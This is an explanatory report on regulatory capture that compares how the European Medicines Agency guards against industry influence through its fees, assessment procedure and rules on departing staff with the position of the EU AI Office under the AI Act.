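# What European medicines regulation teaches about keeping AI oversight bodies independent

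## What are the medicines agency, the AI oversight offices and regulatory capture?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is the European Union body that evaluates new medicines and recommends whether to authorise them. It began work in 1995 and is based in Amsterdam. According to EMA's *About us*, it also supervises medicines and monitors their safety. The much newer AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots and AI agents. National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules.

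EMA and the AI Office both have to judge products made by companies that know far more about those products than outsiders do. This exposes both regulators to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence shifts its regulator's decisions from the public interest towards the industry's. Neither can avoid this risk by keeping companies at a distance, because the companies hold the data and employ many of the specialists. EMA has faced this problem for three decades and has built safeguards against it, while the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

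### Forms of capture

The best-known version of capture theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, typically to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that recent complaints are mostly about agencies that instead weaken their rules or fail to enforce them, which saves the regulated companies money. They call this corrosive capture.

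Firms can influence their regulator through material rewards. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels. An agency may depend for its funds on the firms it regulates, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and individual officials may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. None of this requires a bribe, or even a conversation. For example, officials who expect to work for a company one day have a reason not to antagonise it now.

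A regulator can also come to depend on the industry's knowledge. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which companies dominate a regulatory process by controlling the information that flows into it, often by supplying far too much. Since 1990, regulators and drug-industry associations have met in an international council, the ICH, to agree on the tests that a new drug must pass before sale. For the first 25 years they had equal numbers of votes, an arrangement justified by the industry's technical expertise (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, 2018). This put companies in a position to help write the tests for their own products. After criticism, the council reserved its committee chairs for regulators in 2012, and reforms in 2015 gave regulators the final decision when members cannot agree.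 The industry's role did not necessarily make the tests worse, and common standards also spare companies and patients duplicate trials.

A shared outlook between regulators and industry is the hardest form of regulatory capture to see. Kwak, a law professor, calls it cultural capture and traces it to three tendencies: people more readily accept the views of people in their own group, people they consider higher in status, and people they know socially. In 2010, he writes, staff of a new American consumer-protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the man, who worked for the company's regulator. Such an official may sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the public, so rules against payments and gifts will not prevent this kind of capture. Kwak's evidence for the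 mechanism comes largely from experiments on people who are not regulators. In one, trainee Swiss army officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although platoons were assigned at random. He concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that such loyalties determined a regulator's decision.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too easily. Their own definition requires that regulation move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry intend this and act to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

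- state what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry sought the move and acted effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither industry benefit nor motive is enough to meet this test. A rule that serves the public may also benefit companies. On motive, Carpenter and Moss compare a suspicious tie to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The quarrel gives the police a reason to investigate the son, but gives a court no ground to convict him. Similarly, a regulator's former job, a professor's consultancy fee or an agency's dependence on company money is a risk and a good reason to look closely at the decisions that followed, but it does not prove capture.

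A British case shows why the last step matters. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether drugs offer the National Health Service value for money. *The Political Sociology of NICE* (Abraham and Balendran, 2025) recounts that NICE issued its first negative verdict in October 1999, against the influenza drug Relenza. Executives from three drug companies protested to the Prime Minister, and within a month the government and the industry had formed a joint task force on the industry's competitiveness. In November 2000 NICE reversed its guidance. The public interest is easy to state here (the health service should spend its money where it does patients most good), the policy changed, and the industry certainly acted. But the manufacturer had also submitted more data. Many medical experts in the health service doubted that the evidence had really changed. The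 case for capture is strong if they were right, but if they were wrong, NICE was right to revise its guidance.

Abraham and Balendran prefer "corporate bias" to "capture" as the term for most of what they found. In the older theory of the political scientist Marver Bernstein, a captured agency starts out zealous and softens over years of contact with the industry. Under corporate bias, the industry has privileged access from the beginning, partly through ministers. This difference matters because rules that shield an agency's staff from companies do little if the pressure comes from the government above them. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal protection against such pressure.

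The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls its definition of capture exceptionally demanding and notes the editors' admission that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which American airlines could fly where, but they find the proof of industry's role incomplete. They accept that their test may miss real cases. That is tolerable in a test for accusing an agency of capture, but it makes the test a poor way to decide when to take precautions. Hospitals require surgeons to wash their hands without first proving that a surgeon has infected a patient. Precautions also have drawbacks, since a rule that excludes everyone with a tie to industry may exclude the people who understand the product. The size of the risk therefore matters even where nobody can prove capture.

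The remedy also depends on the degree of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the sensible response to it is to repair the existing regulation.

### How a medicine reaches the market

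A company that wants one authorisation for the whole EU applies to EMA. The company has paid for most of the studies in the file, which are done under international rules on how to design, record and report trials. Six or seven months before applying, it can meet EMA staff to check that the application will be complete.

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) then assesses the application. Each EU country has one member and one alternate on the committee, as do Iceland and Norway, and the committee can add up to five experts in fields such as statistics. Two members from different countries, called rapporteurs, lead the assessment of each new medicine. Each rapporteur builds a team of assessors, mostly from their own national agency, and the two teams judge the same evidence separately. A company that won over one team would still face the other, whose members mostly work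 for a different national agency.

EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* sets out a timetable of up to 210 days of active assessment. The rapporteurs circulate their two reports, and other committee members comment, including peer reviewers who check the reasoning. By day 120 the committee has merged the reports into one and adopted a list of questions. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company answers. A second round follows, generally with a shorter list and a pause of about a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its case before the committee in person. Meanwhile, two members of a separate safety committee examine the company's plan for managing the medicine's risks. The CHMP can also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients. EMA says the CHMP consults external experts in about a quarter of assessments of new medicines.

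The CHMP adopts its opinion by formal vote by day 210. Members reach consensus in 90% of cases. Otherwise the majority decides, and EMA publishes the dissenting opinions, with names, alongside its assessment report. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. Two new rapporteurs then consider only the points the company has raised, using the data the committee already had.

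The opinion is a recommendation. The European Commission takes the legally binding decision, according to EUPATI's patient guide *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*. Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates* reports that the Commission usually decides within 67 days. Oversight continues after a medicine goes on sale. The company must carry out its risk management plan, and the safety committee can require further safety studies in that plan. For some medicines, such as those for very rare diseases, EMA can recommend authorisation on limited evidence, provided that the company supplies more later.

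### What the AI Act requires, and what the AI Office can do

No EU authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its developer releases it. The AI Act places duties on the developer, which it calls the "provider", and gives the AI Office powers to check compliance and correct failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, pass certain information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The documentation must cover how the developer trained and tested the model, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

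Developers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model. This notice warns the AI Office about the model but does not give it a veto over the release.

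These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information, and a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

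The Commission says it will start with technical dialogue with developers and use the AI Office's formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. If a developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. This approach may often be the quickest way to make a model safer, but it also means that capture of the AI Office would probably take the corrosive form, with a dialogue that drags on, an evaluation that never starts or a commitment that is too weak. Critics of an undeserved approval at EMA can at least examine a dated decision and a published assessment, but an investigation that the AI Office never opened may leave no public trace.

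Several researchers expect AI regulators to face heavy pressure. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, and AI meets all three conditions. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, writing about the United States in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy but warn that it can turn into capture. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events for methods of corporate influence and sorted them into 27 patterns (the count comes from the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*). These patterns are evidence that companies try to influence policy, but Carpenter and Moss's standard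 for capture also requires evidence that a policy changed as a result.

### Four exposures

Industry could influence EMA in four ways, and AI oversight has, or may soon have, a counterpart to each. First, company fees supply over nine tenths of EMA's budget, and anyone designing a charge on AI developers would have to decide how far to copy that model. Second, the industry also wants to hire the assessors who understand drug trials, just as AI developers want to hire the engineers who can test AI models. Third, outside experts bring knowledge that a regulator lacks, and many of them gained it by working with companies. Fourth, EMA gives companies non-binding scientific advice on how to design their trials and later evaluates the results. Similarly, the AI Office talks developers through their obligations and may afterwards have to decide whether to fine them.

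## Does funding from company fees bias a medicines regulator?

EMA's budget for 2026 is €615.5 million. Companies supply about 91.5% of it through fees and charges, and the European Union contributes 8.2%, according to EMA's *Funding*. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, put the companies' share at 20% in 1995, when the agency opened, 75% in 2010 and 89% in 2022.

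Other medicines regulators also rely largely on industry money. Demasi compared six of them:

| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that approved the medicine | New drugs approved by a faster route, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (TGA) | 96% | 94% | 20% |
| European Union (EMA) | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| Japan (PMDA) | 85% | not disclosed | 26% |
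| United States (FDA) | 65% | 69% (drugs), 29% (biological products) | 68% |
| Canada (Health Canada) | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |

The American and Canadian fee shares refer only to the budget for human medicines. Among the five regulators that disclosed their approval rates, the two least dependent on fees approved the smallest shares of applications. Critics of fees would predict this, but five agencies are too few to settle the question. Approval rates also depend on which medicines companies submit and whether they withdraw weak applications before the regulator can refuse them. Regulators with higher fee shares did not consistently make more use of faster approval routes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used them most, while Australia's regulator, which has the highest fee share, used them less than any other except Canada's.

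### What a fall in fees would cost EMA

The EU's contribution is too small to make up for a bad year of fee income at EMA. EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) puts fee income at €563.2 million and the EU contribution at €46.3 million. If fee income fell by 10%, EMA would lose €56.3 million, and the EU would have to more than double its contribution to cover the loss.

A shortage of new medicines is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. A company pays €865,200 to apply for authorisation of a medicine with a new active substance. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) lists 424 new drugs that EMA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 39 a year. At the full price, 39 applications would bring in about €34 million, or about 6% of fee income. Unsuccessful applications would add a little more.

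More than half of EMA's fee income, about €318 million, comes from annual fees on medicines already on the market. A company can avoid paying them only by giving up its authorisation and the sales it allows. This makes EMA's income fairly stable and gives any single company little financial leverage. But EMA's budget also depends on how many medicines are on sale, and each approval adds to that number.

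### Who sets the fees and who receives them

*Regulation (EU) 2024/568*, which has applied since January 2025, fixes EMA's fees in law. Each fee must reflect the estimated cost of the work, and total fees should produce neither a deficit nor a large surplus. The application fee pays for the examination, so EMA earns it whether or not the opinion is favourable. Small companies and academic developers can pay less, and the management board can grant further reductions if the European Commission agrees.

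Much of the money passes to national medicines agencies, because their staff do most of the assessment. From the €865,200 fee for a new active substance, the lead rapporteur's agency receives €272,200, the second rapporteur's agency €237,100, and the safety committee rapporteur's agency €25,500. Together they receive 62%, and EMA keeps €330,400. The rates are the same for every country, and a discount for the company does not normally reduce what the national agencies receive. In 2026, EMA expects to pay them €240.4 million, compared with €177.1 million in 2024. The agencies that employ most of the assessors therefore also depend on fees.

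Public bodies decide changes to the fees. Every three years, EMA's management board sends the Commission a report recommending increases or cuts, with evidence of costs, and EMA publishes it. The Commission can then amend the amounts after consulting experts from the member states, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change. The Commission can also adjust fees for inflation. Companies may lobby at any stage, but no stage requires their agreement.

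### How fees could affect decisions

No single fee is large enough to buy a favourable opinion. The €865,200 charge is about 0.14% of EMA's budget, and the money goes to institutions, not to the people who vote. Any bias would have to work indirectly, through the institution's overall interests.

An agency whose income grows with the number of applications may start to treat companies as customers. EMA has this incentive, and it also charges companies up to €98,400 for scientific advice before they apply. Cost-based pricing weakens the incentive, because extra applications bring extra work as well as extra money. Annual fees are the closest financial link in the European system between a favourable opinion and later income. EMA collects them only on authorised medicines, and part of the money pays the rapporteurs' agencies to keep supervising those medicines. An agency that helps to refuse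 a medicine therefore gives up some future income. It also avoids the work of supervision, so the gain from approval is much smaller than the payment.

National agencies might also compete for assessment work. Demasi's *From FDA to MHRA* (The BMJ, 2022) recounts that in 2005 a House of Commons committee feared the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, could neglect public health "as it seeks to win fee income from the companies". EMA pays national agencies for each assessment, which creates some of the conditions for such competition. Work can also become concentrated in one agency. Before Brexit, the MHRA coordinated over 20% of EMA's responses to requests for scientific advice, according to a letter responding to Demasi's article. However, EMA's scientific committees appoint the rapporteurs, and uniform rates prevent agencies from undercutting each other. An agency that wants more work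 has to impress the committee, whose other members read and criticise its reports. Demasi gives no example of a national agency softening an EMA assessment to win work.

In the United States, companies help to negotiate both the fees they pay and the deadlines that come with them. EMA also has deadlines, including the 210 days of active assessment for a new medicine. But these come from the EU's general medicines legislation, and the fee regulation does not make EMA's income depend on meeting them. EMA's system has no counterpart to the American fee negotiations.

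### The American bargain

Until 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's reviews of new drugs. Drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 had spent an average of 31 months under review, and the AIDS epidemic had made such delays hard to defend. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay for additional reviewers and the FDA commits to review deadlines. The original deadlines were six months for drugs the FDA considered therapeutically novel and 12 months, later cut to ten, for the rest. Annual income from these fees rose from about $29 million in 1993 to $884 million in 2016.

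The FDA's fee programme needs renewal every five years. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-door negotiations between the FDA and the drug industry over how the agency will use the money. The two sides then send Congress a letter setting out the FDA's commitments. Fees made up over 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs in the 2025 financial year, so the FDA has a strong reason to avoid failed talks. Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that this process is "the worst kind of arrangement" and lets industry help choose the targets by which Congress and the public judge the agency.

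Since 2003, the law has also required the FDA to meet representatives of the public while it negotiates with industry. Ziaks and colleagues examined the minutes of 22 such meetings from three rounds of negotiation. Patient and disease organisations formed the largest group in each round. In the latest round, 45 of 54 attendees (83%) had ties to the pharmaceutical industry. Only one insurer or other payer took part in any of the rounds. The meetings were mostly listening sessions with presentations by FDA staff, and the negotiations took place separately.

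The 83% figure covers collaborative relationships and seats in an organisation's leadership as well as money, and a patient group that has worked with a drug company may still disagree with the company. The minutes are also too brief to show whether anything said in these meetings changed the outcome. The study does show, however, that the forum meant to balance the industry's influence consisted largely of organisations with industry connections.

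### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

Fees made the FDA faster. Olson, an economist, attributes a 50% increase in review speed to the fee programme. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, concluded that approval times fell much further than they would have without the fee laws. But the amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source when Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) analysed 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period that included many years without fees. Every 100 additional FDA staff were associated with reviews 3.3 months shorter.

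The harder question is whether reviewers working against a deadline miss things. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If deadlines lead to hasty approvals, the drugs approved just before them should have more safety problems later. In the original analysis, 14% of those drugs later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others.

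The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on American drug labels, but said the FDA's own records were missing many too. He published his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

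The threefold difference remained after the correction, but it is based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings could change the rates noticeably. Difficult cases may also take longer and so pile up just before a deadline, and those drugs would have been riskier whatever the timetable. The FDA rejected the idea that its staff approve drugs to meet deadlines. Janet Woodcock, then its director of drug evaluation, said that "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. An FDA spokesperson added that John Jenkins, the official who directed new drug reviews, had authorised managers to miss a deadline when necessary. However, that permission dates from 2008, and the drugs in the study were approved earlier.

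*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) instead measured the length of each review. It covered 310 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA in the first two years after approval. There were 96,751 reports, including 17,797 deaths. The model controlled for how widely patients used each drug, their age, sex and illnesses, and how novel the drug was, among other things. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government agency that helped fund the work. A report does not prove that the drug caused the reaction, but that weakness affects slowly and quickly reviewed drugs alike.

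After accounting for review speed, Olson found little association between fees and adverse reactions. Defenders of fees can say this gives no sign that FDA reviewers became more lenient because companies were paying. Critics can reply that the fee programme sped up reviews, so holding speed constant removes the main way in which fees could do harm. Both readings fit the data, and together they suggest that a taxpayer-funded FDA with the same staff and deadlines would have run much the same risk. Faster approval also helps patients who need the drug, and Olson's count of adverse reactions does not include the harm that a slower review would have done to them.

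### Why safety withdrawals settle little

Several researchers have looked instead at how many drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the share withdrawn before the fee laws and during the first two fee periods, though they called this part of their work preliminary. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA’s drug approval*, cited a later study that found black box warnings and safety withdrawals had increased since the approval process changed. Withdrawals are rare, and a warning may result from better monitoring as easily as from a careless review.

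Canada began charging companies fees in 1994. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs*, followed the 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had left the market, nearly all for safety reasons. The share was 3.9% for drugs approved in 1990–1994 and 4.4% for those approved in 2005–2009, and it barely varied in between.

This is weak evidence against the idea that fees made reviews less careful, because each five-year period had only five to seven withdrawals. The margin of error for the last period runs from 0.6% to 8.2%, so the true rate could have doubled without the study detecting it. There had also been the least time for problems to appear with the most recent drugs. Reports of adverse reactions in Canada rose by about 800% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If monitoring had become better at finding dangerous drugs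 but withdrawals stayed level, Lexchin argues, the reviews before approval may have become less strict. He adds that only the regulator's internal documents could show which explanation is right.

### What is missing for EMA

All of these studies concern North America. Neither Demasi nor the French medical journal Prescrire, which wants the EU to end EMA's reliance on fees, points to a study that isolates the effect of fees on EMA's decisions, and there may not be one. Such a study would be difficult because EMA has charged fees since it opened, so there is no earlier period without fees to compare with. The share of its funding that comes from fees also rose gradually, alongside changes in science, law and EU membership.

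Comparing EMA with the FDA is a poor test of whether fees cause bias because the FDA also depends on fees. A study of 107 applications from 2014–2016, which Lau and Seifert cite, found that the two agencies reached the same decision in 91–98% of cases and that most disagreements concerned how to interpret evidence of a drug's efficacy. This suggests that EMA is not unusually lenient, but the comparison cannot reveal a bias that both agencies share, particularly as both receive most of their evidence from the same companies.

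Raw withdrawal figures do not help much either. Lexchin gives a rate of 5.5% for new active substances that EMA approved between 1999 and 2009 (16 of 289), compared with 4.2% for Canada and the 2.9% that other researchers found for American drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. EMA may have approved more unsafe drugs or removed them more readily, and the periods also differ.

Better data may now be available, because the European Union's fee regulation requires EMA to publish a detailed breakdown of what it pays national agencies. Researchers could use it to check whether rapporteurs from the agencies that earn most from EMA work raise fewer major objections than others, or take the company's side more often when the committee is divided. A difference would not prove capture, since agencies with a lot of EMA work may simply be more experienced. But it would be a first step towards the kind of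 evidence that Carpenter and Moss demand, and it would come directly from the European system.

### Fees or public money

The best argument for fees is that funding for reviewers grows with their workload. When companies submit more medicines, EMA and the national agencies receive more money to assess them, without waiting for a government to agree. A regulator without enough staff may keep an effective medicine from patients for months. David Kessler, who led the FDA when its fee programme began, says fees have made the agency stronger "on balance", though he also warns of "subtle biases" (POGO, *FDA depends on industry funding*). Fees also save taxpayers money. To replace EMA's fees, the EU would have to find another €563 million a year, twelve times what it contributes now.

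Public money does not guarantee independence either. Drug company executives took their complaint about the British verdict on Relenza to the Prime Minister, and a regulator that depends on an annual government grant has reason to fear a minister who listens to such complaints. The annual fees that companies pay EMA are fixed in law, so a displeased minister cannot easily cut its income.

Opponents consider the conflict of interest unacceptable even if its effects can't be measured. Prescrire's *Corporate influence on medicines policy and on regulatory decision-making needs more scrutiny* (2020) argues that EMA needs to be "weaned off" fees because companies that keep returning become its regular clients. Donald Light, an American sociologist who has studied drug regulation for decades, told Demasi that fee dependence is a fundamental conflict of interest. He also proposed a separate drug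 safety board with the money and authority to investigate harm to patients, much as independent boards investigate air accidents. The board would not change how the regulator is funded, but it could expose bad decisions that the regulator would rather not revisit.

The critics' most concrete complaint is about what fees pay for. In 2006 fees supplied 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre. In a report on drug safety, the US National Academies found that the centre had used its additional staff mostly to speed up reviews and do related work, including meeting with companies. Other duties, such as detecting the risks of drugs already in use, had not grown at the same pace. This kind of distortion can happen even when every reviewer is honest, and a count of approvals and refusals would not reveal it. EMA is probably less exposed to it, because its annual fees help pay for monitoring medicines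 after approval.

Some people who work with the industry also want more public funding for regulators. The seven drug development specialists who wrote the letter to The BMJ declared extensive industry ties and warmly defended the MHRA. They argued that unscientific or dogmatic regulation also causes deaths by delaying medicines. Yet they agreed that adequate public funding was preferable to "excessive reliance" on company fees. This concession is stronger evidence than their praise for the MHRA, because companies would gain little from a regulator that depended less on their fees.

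Davis would accept either general taxation or a levy on drug companies. EMA's annual fees already resemble a levy, since companies owe them regardless of what EMA is deciding that year, but each new authorisation adds to EMA's income. Lawmakers could remove that link by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among companies according to their sales. A new approval would then change each company's share but not EMA's income. The same method could also suit a charge on AI developers.

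## What happens when medicines regulators' staff move to industry?

Company fees go to EMA as an institution, but a job offer goes to an individual official. When people move between a regulator and the industry it regulates (the revolving door), there are two risks. Officials may go easy on a future employer while they are still in office, and after they move they can use confidential knowledge and old friendships on its behalf. European rules deal mainly with conduct after the move. The best-known research on whether the prospect of an industry job changes officials' decisions comes from the United States.

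### Thomas Lönngren's departure

Thomas Lönngren, a pharmacist who had spent more than 20 years at Sweden's medicines authority, ran EMA from January 2001 until 31 December 2010. Three days before he left, he wrote to Pat O'Mahony, the chair of EMA's management board, that he would start work as a consultant on 1 January. He planned to advise drug companies, regulators and other organisations, and to take non-executive board seats in the pharmaceutical sector. O'Mahony replied on 11 January 2011 that there were no objections, "having regard to your assurances" that the work would cause no conflict of interest.

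Lönngren began working with companies within weeks of leaving EMA. On 17 January he signed a contract with NDA, a consultancy that helps drug companies get their products approved in Europe, and began a six-month arrangement with Essex Woodlands, a venture capital firm that invests in health care. On 27 January he agreed to join the board of CBio, an Australian drug research company. EMA heard about his activities from the press and third parties, and on 8 February its acting director asked him for a full list, according to EMA's *Joint Committee Opinion n.1/2011 of 8 March 2011*.

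Five campaign groups then protested to the European commissioner responsible for EMA. In an open letter, BEUC's *Conflict of interest for former EMA Executive Director Thomas Lönngren* (2011), they complained that he apparently had no cooling-off period and faced no restrictions on what he could do for NDA's clients. They also feared he could use his network to influence pending legislation, such as the revision of the EU's rules on clinical trials.

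EU law already required EMA to consult a joint committee of management and staff representatives in such cases. The acting director set one up on 15 February, five weeks after O'Mahony had approved the plans. The committee met four times and noted that it had to rely on the information Lönngren supplied. His lawyers told the committee that his work for NDA concerned the economic assessment of medicines, which is outside EMA's remit, and that CBio was years away from seeking any authorisation.

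On 17 March the management board approved the activities he had declared but restricted his work for two years after he left. Under EMA's *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (2011), he could not hold a managerial, executive or consultative role in a drug company or industry association. He also could not advise companies on products within EMA's remit, contact EMA staff or committee members professionally, or accompany companies to meetings with the agency. Two board members voted against the decision. EMA's *Minutes of the 70th meeting of the Management Board* (2011) record that the European Parliament's representatives objected because they believed his strategic advice to companies was closely connected with confidential information he had gained as director. The board regretted his late notice and said it expected the next director to declare any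 plans before leaving office.

The restrictions were broad, but while Lönngren could not be a consultant to a drug company, he could advise the management of a consultancy whose clients were drug companies. Campaigners were not satisfied, as The BMJ reported in *Lobby groups call for closure of “revolving door” between drug regulators*. The restrictions expired at the end of 2012. By mid-2022 he described himself on LinkedIn as advising pharmaceutical companies worldwide on drug development, focusing on regulation and market access, according to Prescrire's *Revolving door between the public and private sectors*.

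EMA's *Activities of former EMA Executive Director Thomas Lönngren* explains that the board had asked whether, after leaving, Lönngren might misuse confidential information or improperly influence EMA's decisions. The board did not examine whether the prospect of this work had affected his decisions as director, and the campaigners did not accuse him of that in their letter.

### What Article 16 requires

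The EU Staff Regulations govern the employment of EU officials, and Article 16 covers what they do after leaving. It applies by analogy to EMA's staff, who work on fixed or open-ended contracts and are not permanent officials. The European Parliament and the Council tightened it in *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1023/2013* (2013). The practical details come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018), which EMA also follows. Staff of the AI Office work for the Commission, so these rules cover them directly. The procedure runs as follows:

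1. For two years after leaving, former staff must tell the institution about any occupation they intend to take up, paid or unpaid, at least 30 working days before it starts.
2. The institution checks whether the new work is related to what the person did in their last three years of service and whether it could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. It considers, for example, whether the person would handle the same files, represent outside interests to former colleagues, or cast doubt on their own past impartiality.
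3. The joint committee gives an opinion.
4. Within 30 working days of the notice, the institution approves the work, approves it with conditions or forbids it. If it does not reply in time, the law treats its silence as acceptance.

Conditions usually bar departing staff from working on files they handled or from professional contact with former colleagues. The Commission's decision requires any ban to be proportionate, balancing integrity against the fundamental right to choose an occupation. Duties of discretion and confidentiality last for life. People who break the rules risk disciplinary action and, in some cases, the loss of pension rights.

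The institution must also, in principle, forbid former senior officials to lobby its staff for 12 months after they leave, on behalf of an employer or client, about matters for which they were responsible in their last three years of service. Each year it must publish how it applied this ban, with a list of the cases it assessed. The ban does not stop a former director from joining a drug company the day after leaving and, as worded, it allows the director to advise a colleague who then does the lobbying.

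Lönngren's three days' notice would break today's rules, and he would have to wait for an answer before starting work. However, the lobbying ban that the reform made compulsory is narrower and shorter than the limits EMA's board imposed on him in 2011, after his case became public.

### How EMA treats its senior leavers

In April 2014 EMA released a guide for departing staff, dated October 2013 (Stanton, 2014, *EMA issues guidance to ensure job transparency for departing staff*). Since November 2020 it has also published where its former senior staff go to work and any restrictions on those staff. Its published decisions include ones on Guido Rasi, Lönngren's successor (2021), Fergus Sweeney (2023) and Stefano Marino, the former head of the legal department (2024).

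| Leaver | New work | EMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lönngren, 2011 | Own consultancy, with roles at NDA, Essex Woodlands and CBio | Approved, with limits for two years |
| Rasi, 2021 | Scientific director of a medical education provider | Approved without conditions |
| Rasi, 2021 | Chair of a university hospital's clinical trials centre | Approved, but no individual contact with EMA staff about his former work for two years |
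| Sweeney, 2023 | Board member of an academic forum on cancer drug development | Approved without conditions |
| Marino, 2024 | Senior consultant at the law firm DLA Piper | Approved, but no professional contact with EMA staff for two years and a permanent ban on his former cases |

The contact ban, which EMA calls a "distance clause", goes further than the lobbying ban in Article 16. It covers any work-related conversation, although former staff can still use the channels open to the public. EMA also applies the ban to people who join consultancies and other firms that serve drug companies. Over the years, EMA has widened its definition of the pharmaceutical industry to include these firms, which closes the gap that Lönngren's work for NDA had exposed.

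Marino's case was the most awkward of these because he had been responsible for EMA's legal services contract with DLA Piper, the firm that was about to employ him. On 9 January 2024, almost nine months before he was due to start there, EMA took the contract away from him and ended his direct contact with the firm. It concluded that the new job conflicted with its interests but could go ahead with conditions. These steps protected EMA's later dealings with the firm, but they could not establish whether he had managed the contract impartially before he declared his plans. Nothing in the decision suggests that he had not.

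EMA's lawyers had drawn criticism before. Vincenzo Salvatore chaired the joint committee that examined Lönngren's activities in 2011. In 2012 he left EMA's legal department for the European life sciences regulation practice of Sidley Austin, an American law firm. BioWorld's *EMA under fire again for lax stance on conflict of interest* reported that EMA's top legal expert had joined a US firm the week after leaving.

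### Recruits from industry

Marino, who succeeded Salvatore in June 2013, had moved in the opposite direction, from industry to EMA. He had spent 23 years in the drug industry, most recently at the Italian company Sigma-Tau, and had chaired the trademark committee of EFPIA, the industry's European lobby group. In *EMA's revolving door with Big Pharma*, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that he then reviewed EMA's draft policy on publishing clinical trial data. EMA had barred him from matters concerning Sigma-Tau, but this policy affected every drug company, and EFPIA had criticised the original, more open proposal. The campaign group argued that EMA should ban such conflicts of interest instead of managing them.

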